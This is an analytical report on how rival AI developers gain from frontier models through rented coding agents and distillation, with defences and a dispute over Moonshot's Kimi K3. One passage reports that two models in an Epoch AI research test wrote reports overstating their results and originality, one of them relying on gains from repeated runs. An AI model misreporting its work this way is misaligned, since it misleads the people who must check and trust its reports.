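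This gap could narrow even if users learn nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 coped much worse with badly written requests than those of 2026. If newer models need less skilful handling, novices can use more of their ability.

### Rival developers as customers

Companies that build AI models also use them, especially for programming. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) writes that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well placed to know, but the company also sells such a system. A follower that rents a coding agent can use it to write training software, find faults or run experiments without distilling the underlying model.

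Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for standard comparisons and safety work, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, so losing access delayed the release only briefly, if at all.

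Developers in China have used Claude Code too, despite the regional ban. In Into Asia's podcast interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang Chi, who worked at the Chinese company's AI laboratory from 2025 to 2026, discusses how widely the tool is used. In July 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, which suggests that some of them had been using it. Hale (2026), in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, connects the ban with the discovery that the tool was checking whether its users were in China.

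How much a coding agent speeds up a rival's research depends on how much of that research is coding. Suppose coding takes half of a ten-week project and an agent makes the coding four times as fast. The coding takes 1.25 weeks instead of five, so the whole project takes 6.25 weeks, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even instant coding would only halve the project's length. A team can gain more by changing how it works, for instance by writing code to test many ideas it would once have argued over, but each test also needs computing time.

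Direct evidence from inside the companies is scarce. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had earlier reported that its staff were four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but this need not mean four times the research progress, and rivals could not rent that model.

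Current models are also better at doing the engineering than at finding a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can find one. The test was based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and instructions to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

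GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when training times were similar and the comparison excluded the part of the gain that came from repeating runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, and the gain it reported came from the same kind of repetition. Both models wrote reports that made their results look better and more original than they were, so a rival relying on them would have had to check everything.

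Knowing the SDPO technique helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and gave up after several bad results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar trouble in a separate study, where the agents could do the engineering but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach.

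The test probably understates what a rival gains from renting these models. Epoch AI compared the models with a human success, and readers can't tell from the published paper how many other human ideas failed. The models also worked alone, whereas a rival's researchers can supply the idea and notice when an agent is mistaking noise for a real effect. METR's factor of 1.8 came from people and models working together, which is closer to a rival's situation.

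Models also do better when the method is already known. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train the smaller Luna model from fairly loose instructions, according to The Decoder. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the best score on PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents post-train other language models, rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 in roughly six months. A follower can learn about SDPO from a public paper, but it still needs people or agents who can make it work, and a hosted agent can do some of that work.

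The leader has the same tools, often earlier and with fewer restrictions, so a follower catches up only if it gains more from them than the leader does. Zhang Chi believes that the gap between Chinese and American laboratories is widening, even though Claude Code was ubiquitous at his old laboratory. How much a follower would lose without access depends on how good its next-best agent is. OpenAI could use its own models when Anthropic cut it off, but a small developer with a weak model would have to rent from another company or run the best open-weight model.

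## How a rival trains on a released model's outputs

Distillation is the most direct way to use access to someone else's model to build one's own. One model, called the student, learns from answers supplied by another, called the teacher. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the procedure is the same when the teacher belongs to someone else.

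Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1, its own open-weight model from January 2025, into several much smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained R1 and what the smaller models gained from it.

### The procedure

A rival developer starts by choosing prompts, which should cover the skills it wants and be hard enough that the teacher succeeds where the student fails. Questions with checkable answers are especially useful. To train R1, DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems and tens of thousands of questions in science and logic. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) points out that good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, so a rival may run short of prompts before money for queries.

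The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones. For one of R1's own training sets, DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept those that were readable and reached the right result. Its software compared mathematical answers with known solutions and removed text that repeated itself or mixed languages. Filtering is not always necessary. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports fine-tuning a student on all of R1's answers to 920 competition problems, although about one in seven was wrong.

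The rival then uses supervised fine-tuning to adjust the student's weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable. A capable developer would probably follow this with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on the same mathematics questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The combination gave the highest accuracy. Distillation mainly increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to solve them on the first attempt.

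### Two training objectives

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one of them. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed for neural networks in general, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces

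full-distribution loss = − Σ p(v) log q(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The alternative needs only the text. If the teacher wrote token w at this point, training reduces

sampled-text loss = − log q(w).

Minimising the sum of this quantity over every token is the same as maximising the likelihood of the teacher's text.

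Suppose only three tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The full-distribution loss is 0.89. The sampled-text loss is 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which token the teacher draws, and averages 0.89 over many draws. Training on either loss therefore changes the student in the same way on average, but a single draw carries much less information than the full list of probabilities, so a student needs more text to learn the same thing from samples.

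The small probabilities can be surprisingly informative. As Hinton and colleagues put it, a picture of a BMW has very little chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. To give such differences more weight, they compute the probabilities from the network's raw scores z with a temperature T:

p(v) = e^(z(v)/T) / Σ e^(z(u)/T).

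A higher temperature T evens out the probabilities. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. In a test on handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors and a smaller student network made 146. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like.

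A rival using a hosted model can normally train only on its sampled text, because the service returns text without the token probabilities. These probabilities were once widely available through APIs, but Libon and colleagues note that many providers have restricted them because they make a model easier to copy. Anyone who downloads open weights can compute every token's probability, so an open-weight release gives a rival more information to train on than hosted access does.

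Training on sampled text is also an old method. Kim and Rush introduced it for machine translation in 2016. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) says that they trained a large model, had it translate a set of sentences, and trained a smaller model on the sentences paired with their translations. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" would be a more accurate name for what developers now call distillation.

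### The teacher as a grader

A hosted model can help with reinforcement learning as well, by marking the student's work. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes 16 answers to a question and each answer receives a reward r. The training program then computes each answer's advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers are right (r = 1) and twelve are wrong (r = 0), each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6.

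For mathematics, a simple program can determine whether r is 1 or 0. No such program exists for an essay or a business plan, but a strong language model can score either against a list of criteria. Anthropic says, in an account quoted by Interconnects, that DeepSeek used Claude this way. The rival gets judgements of its own model's attempts, with hardly any text to imitate.

A developer can train a separate reward model on a grader's judgements instead of consulting the grader at every training step. DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and trained a reward model on 66,000 of the resulting preferences. A rival could do the same with judgements from a hosted model. With any such grader, the student can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of improving. DeepSeek ran into this problem and used preference rewards only in the last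 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

### What students gain

DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen series, on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did no reinforcement learning on these models, although it expected that this would improve them considerably. For comparison, it trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone.

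| Model | AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
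| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

On AIME, even the smallest student beat the versions of GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%) that DeepSeek tested. The 32B student also did far better than the 32B model that had no teacher, even though that model had gone through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues found instead that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every comparison. Teacher quality may explain much of the difference. Their main teacher had 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's teacher, R1, has 671 billion. DeepSeek's students were also trained on a very large number of examples. If teacher quality does explain much of the difference, distillation is most attractive to a follower when the teacher is far better than any model the follower could build itself.

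The R1 students learned from sampled text, which a hosted model also provides. (DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on samples, although an Epoch AI essay says the students had access to R1's full probabilities.) But DeepSeek had access to R1's complete reasoning, while most hosted models show a rival only a summary of theirs.

That essay, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), puts the amount of text at only around 4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. DeepSeek had pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many. Much smaller sets can work when the student is large and the test is fairly easy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares the R1 students with Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K, a small collection of carefully chosen solutions. At 32B, the s1K model scored 87% on MATH and the R1 student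 scored 91%. On AIME, which is harder, they scored 37% and 83%. At 1.5B, the s1K model was far behind on both tests.

### How much computing a teacher saves

Many followers have roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. It tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower's computing several times as effective, but probably not ten times. If distillation made it four times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

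The evidence behind this estimate is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. On MATH, the R1 students matched models that had used at least hundreds of times as much pretraining compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Savings on one benchmark can exaggerate the general effect, so Epoch AI also looked for models that did well across many benchmarks. Olmo 3, a family of open models, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The last two savings are in training tokens and parameters, neither of which converts neatly into compute.

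<br>

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question under controlled conditions. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts ordinary text. The student's loss L_S followed the formula

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is, both absolutely and relative to the student:

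g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁).

Here L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

As the student and its training set grow, the bracket in the first formula shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. A better teacher has a lower L_T, but it also has a higher g because it is harder for a weak student to imitate. Past a certain point, the rise in g outweighs the fall in L_T and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

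Busbridge and colleagues also found that if the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of computing, which is larger for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining does just as well. If the developer must first train the teacher and wants only one student from it, ordinary pretraining is the better choice. A public release puts a rival in the first situation, since another company has already paid for the teacher. The thresholds may not carry over to hosted models, because the experiments used the teacher's full probabilities and concerned pretraining instead of fine-tuning.

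### Where distillation falls short

Small student models lose some of their teacher's breadth. The 1.5B student in DeepSeek's experiment reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but less than half of its score on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing alone would give 25%. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's mini models are often weaker at recalling facts, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. A follower that wants to build a general rival to a frontier model therefore still needs a large base model.

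The teacher's answers can also make the student worse. Interconnects reports many cases in which data from a particular teacher unexpectedly had this effect, and describes finding out which data helps as a research problem in its own right. One possible reason is that the training objective heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote. Javaheri and colleagues explain that the student may respond by spreading its probability over more kinds of answer, including wrong ones.

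Safety training often fails to carry over to the student model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research in which distilled models lost the teacher's safeguards, so a rival may copy much of the capability but little of the safety training. A student can also become more capable than its teacher. Some students did in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, and further reinforcement learning can take a student beyond what it copied.

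A rival cannot replace that further training with purchased text, because reinforcement learning needs the student model's own attempts, including its mistakes. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning. The rival also needs many tasks with reliable scoring and the software to run them at scale.

### Whether the teacher supplies only a start

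Because of these requirements, some argue that distillation matters less than its reputation suggests. They say the teacher's data mostly gives the student a starting point, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. If leaders cut off access, followers could sample many answers from their own models and train on the best ones, or pay human experts to write worked solutions. With or without access, they would have to solve the harder problems of building varied tasks, scoring them accurately and stopping models from cheating.

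The main evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning. Although its outputs were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's.

Other models may have influenced R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added them deliberately. They therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, before any developer had released a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned in the usual way. This is good evidence that followers can develop reasoning without a teacher model, though 22.3% is well below R1-Zero's score.

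Training first on a teacher's examples can still save much time and computing. In DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong, because they all receive the same reward. A model that solves a type of problem 1% of the time will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts on about 15% of such questions. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to 10%, that share rises to about 81%, and much less computing is wasted.

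DeepSeek's results show that a model can improve greatly from training on relatively few examples. An early version of R1, fine-tuned on several thousand rewritten answers from R1-Zero, scored 59.0% on AIME before its main reinforcement learning, compared with 15.6% for the base model. DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero to get those answers, but a rival with access to a strong hosted model can ask it for similar ones.

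How much a follower would lose without a teacher model probably depends on the follower's size and the skill being trained. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning from scratch on a 7B and a 16B model, saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and succeeded only with larger models. So a teacher is more useful to developers that can afford only small models. It is also more useful for skills that can't be checked automatically, such as good writing. A large developer can do without a teacher for mathematics and programming, but it may take longer to reach the same level.

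### Defences and their cost to users

Developers try to make their models harder to distil, but most of the measures also affect honest customers.

*Hidden or summarised reasoning.* OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, Anthropic also has a smaller model shorten the comments it writes between actions. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that report, describes how the company tested both measures by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The measures clearly reduced these models' gains on coding and hacking tests, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

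Javaheri and colleagues are more pessimistic, because in their experiments students trained on summaries did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on the full reasoning. They could apply reinforcement learning only to models of up to 3B parameters and tested only mathematics, so the result may not hold for frontier-sized students or other subjects. Summaries also take away one way for users to check how the model reached its answer, though they are less likely than the full reasoning to reveal passwords and other sensitive information.

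*Output changes that spoil training.* A developer can alter a model's text so that it remains useful to readers but misleads a "student" model trained on it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that favours tokens expected to increase the student's errors. The strength of this effect is adjustable, but a stronger setting also worsens the answers of the original model, or "teacher". Libon and colleagues report that a fall of about 40% in the student's accuracy on school mathematics came with a 20% fall in the teacher's. Few customers would accept that loss in the teacher's accuracy, and Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% fall would be too much for a commercial service. They also found that reinforcement learning nearly erased the difference between students of a mildly altered teacher and students of an unaltered one. The changes can also leave visible oddities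 in the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes a version that keeps the text coherent by concentrating on the sentences that most influence the answer.

Any defence that works on one answer at a time is hard to aim at rivals without also affecting legitimate users. A mathematician may want every step of a proof, and so may a rival collecting proofs to train on, so leaving out steps makes the answer worse for both. Blocking whole subjects is more effective. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters stopped one developer's attempt to copy its hacking skills, though the filters also hindered some legitimate security work.

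*Account checks.* Providers can limit how many requests a customer makes, verify identities and look for groups of accounts that send related prompts. Some researchers have also proposed watermarks, statistical patterns in the text that could help a developer show that a rival had trained on it. These measures leave the answers largely intact, but customers lose some privacy, and businesses with unusual but innocent patterns of use may be suspected. They are the only measures here that could reveal a rival using the model as a grader, since a score is useful for training even without any reasoning. However, rivals can spread their requests over many accounts, and Javaheri and colleagues conclude from public reports that providers probably still detect most campaigns only after the rival has the answers.

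## What is known about how much distillation has sped up rivals

In controlled tests, learning from a good teacher model can cut the computing a student model needs severalfold. The effect on real companies is harder to measure, because trailing companies seldom publish everything they trained on, and the companies and officials who accuse them of distillation have not said how many months they gained. The best-documented accusations concern Chinese developers, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government say trained on outputs from Claude, GPT and other hosted models. There is fairly strong evidence that several of these developers collected answers in bulk, but much weaker evidence about how far behind they would be otherwise.

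### The size of the campaigns

Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which is one request to Claude and its answer. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, or more than 16 million in all. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. The totals in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger:

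| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 230–575 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | 120–300 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 34–85 billion |
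| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 4–10 billion |

These total about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The token estimates assume that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, a range suggested in February by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3. He used it to estimate that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a developer could reasonably use ten times as many. On the same assumption, the exchanges in the September report would total 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens, roughly 95 to 240 times the Olmo 3 dataset.

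Lambert may assume too many tokens per exchange. US security agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which, read literally, suggests closer to 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, the total would be 190 billion tokens, still more than nine times the size of the Olmo 3 dataset, but Moonshot's share would be only 23 billion and Z.ai's 3.4 billion.

Many of the exchanges also had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build training software and to study model architectures, which is closer to using a coding assistant than to distillation.

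A developer can benefit from much smaller amounts than these. DeepSeek's small R1 students improved greatly after training on 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation substantially improved coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Most of the developers therefore collected enough to matter, even on the low estimate. Beyond a certain point, though, a larger count is weak evidence of a larger gain.

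The company that collected the most from Claude, according to Anthropic's figures, did not have the best model. Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, and on a daily average about eight times as many as to Z.ai. Yet when Interconnects ranked laboratories by their best models in July, it placed Moonshot third, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba eighth. Some of Alibaba's data may have gone into models that came out after the ranking, and Z.ai and Moonshot may have relied more on other American models.

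The totals cover only the exchanges that Anthropic detected on its own service. OpenAI and Google also reported campaigns in February, and Lawfare mentions one that sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. Nobody has published a total for all the American companies.

### How far to trust the counts

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, in some cases by matching account data to particular employees, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry replied in September that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) cites a Chinese specialist in intellectual property who thinks American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law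 clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit might have forced both sides to produce records.

Evidence of distillation also comes from sources independent of Anthropic. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November article, republished as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Some of the researchers openly described their methods. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

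Most of the examples Reuters gives concern particular skills in smaller models, so they are poor evidence about competition at the frontier. Some of the teacher models were also easy to replace. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported in February 2026 that they had used plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate AI agents. The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1 had beaten GPT-4o at competition mathematics a year earlier, and much stronger Chinese models were available by 2026. The team could probably have used a Chinese model as the teacher, perhaps with some loss of convenience or quality.

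The companies' behaviour is some evidence that they valued the newest models. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its own model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax probably would not have switched if any strong model would do. But a developer may value the best teacher model highly because it saves money or computing, without depending on it.

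### The September 2026 advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the strongest official claim in a joint advisory on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and had made development "significantly shorter" and cheaper.

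The agencies do not estimate the speedup in months. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy, but a large campaign shows a company's effort, which can differ a good deal from its gain. The agencies may hold classified evidence of the effect, but the public document mainly lists which American models each company used and for what purposes, such as software engineering, mathematics and writing.

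Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither was public in the stated period, and R1 had already come out in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, so only the dates may be wrong. Still, it is impossible to tell from the list what helped the original R1, the model that first persuaded many people that Chinese developers were close behind.

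The agencies make a better point about cost. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of data. If DeepSeek obtained valuable training examples from American models, someone else paid part of the cost of producing them. In that case, the low figure is weak evidence that another company could get the same result for the same money without a model to distill from.

### Kimi K3 and the two-week objection

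The most specific dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. K3 ranked second on the general index from the evaluation company Vals AI and third on the index from Artificial Analysis. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The September advisory repeated the claim and called the amount of Fable data significant, but gave no figure.

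Critics thought the dates made this nearly impossible. Braden Hancock, a researcher and co-founder of Snorkel AI, pointed out in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) that Fable had been public only since 1 July. He did not believe a developer could collect so much data, train a model on it and release the model in two weeks.

Hancock's dates leave out Fable's first launch, when it was public for three days from 9 June. A developer that collected answers then would have had almost five weeks to use them before K3's release. By Anthropic's later count, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, three days would yield 750,000 exchanges, nearly as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a developer with its software ready could start on the first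 day.

Five weeks is a short time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have finished most or all of the pretraining before Fable's launch, and had probably begun post-training too. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, or used Fable to grade K3's attempts. This might have improved K3's coding or how it works through long tasks, but it could not have produced the underlying model's broad ability.

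Anthropic's own evidence offers little support for the claim about Fable. According to its September report, the vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed in that ten-day period went to models in the older Opus class. The only distillation case involving Fable in the report is an attempt by Z.ai. Anthropic may have kept other evidence private, or Moonshot may have reached Fable through a service whose records Anthropic could not see. However, Anthropic published a case about Opus even though it was better placed than anyone to document the distillation of Fable and had an obvious reason to do so.

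The earlier Claude models are more plausible teachers than Fable. By February, Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, aimed at reasoning, coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. The September advisory dates Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 at the latest and lists Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 among its teachers. Moonshot would have had plenty of time to use these models' answers in K3. The two-week objection therefore weakens the claim that K3 is largely a copy of Fable, but it does not settle whether a year of access to Claude helped. If it did, withholding only Fable would have made little difference to K3.

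When Moonshot launched K3, before Kratsios made his accusation, it attributed the model's strength to changes in architecture, including a new way of handling long texts. K3 also has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token (16 of 896 experts). Moonshot says these changes, together with better training and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor K2 at turning computing into capability.

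The 2.5-fold gain is a useful figure but does not settle the dispute, because it includes improvements in data, which could include answers from Claude. Outsiders who download the weights can confirm that the architecture is new, since the design has to be public for anyone to run the model, but they cannot easily tell how much of the gain came from the architecture.

More computing power, rather than distillation, could also explain part of K3's progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kratsios alleged Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. Lambert has also heard that Chinese laboratories obtained substantial computing power despite the controls. He notes that they have fewer customers to serve, so they can devote more of that power to training.

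Lambert concluded that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He argued that if fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 or Z.ai's GLM by training on their outputs, and they had not done so. This is a sound argument that distillation alone does not make a frontier model. Moonshot also needed a strong base model and a good system for reinforcement learning, and a company without them would gain much less from the same data. But a company that has them could still save time by training on a stronger model's answers. K3 had been out for only days when Lambert spoke, so his claim that others could not easily catch up with it was still a prediction.

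Based on the evidence, Moonshot likely built most of K3's ability itself, and it is fairly likely that earlier Claude models helped with coding and agentic work. Fable probably contributed little.

### K3's weakness at hacking

The joint test of K3 by the British and American government institutes provides a different kind of evidence. K3 was close to the leaders on general indices, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind them at hacking:

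| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress in the simulated network attack | Step 28.5 of 32 | Step 17 | Step 11 |

A full exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 failed to produce one in all 41 tasks, which is unlikely to be bad luck. A model that could succeed on 10% of such tasks would have about a 1% chance of failing all 41.

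The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this pattern. Because of Anthropic's filters, a developer collecting Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but very few of building exploits. A model trained on those answers could come close to Claude in general use but remain weak at hacking. The institutes tested the American models with their filters off, so they measured a skill that the public, including rival developers, could hardly access.

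The results fit that account, but also others. Moonshot may have put little effort into teaching K3 to hack. Reinforcement learning for exploits requires many realistic targets and a lot of computing power, and a company with limited chips might prefer to use them for skills that customers pay for. In that case, K3 would have the same weakness even if Moonshot had never used Claude.

Long, difficult tasks also magnify differences between models. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 93% of the time will complete 48% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 75% of the time will complete only 6%. A general index made up of shorter tasks would show a much smaller gap between the two models.

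K3's general ranking may overstate its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored considerably closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than in CAISI's tests, some of which were private. If the same is true of K3, its general ability was further behind the frontier than its third place suggests, and its hacking score is less of an anomaly.

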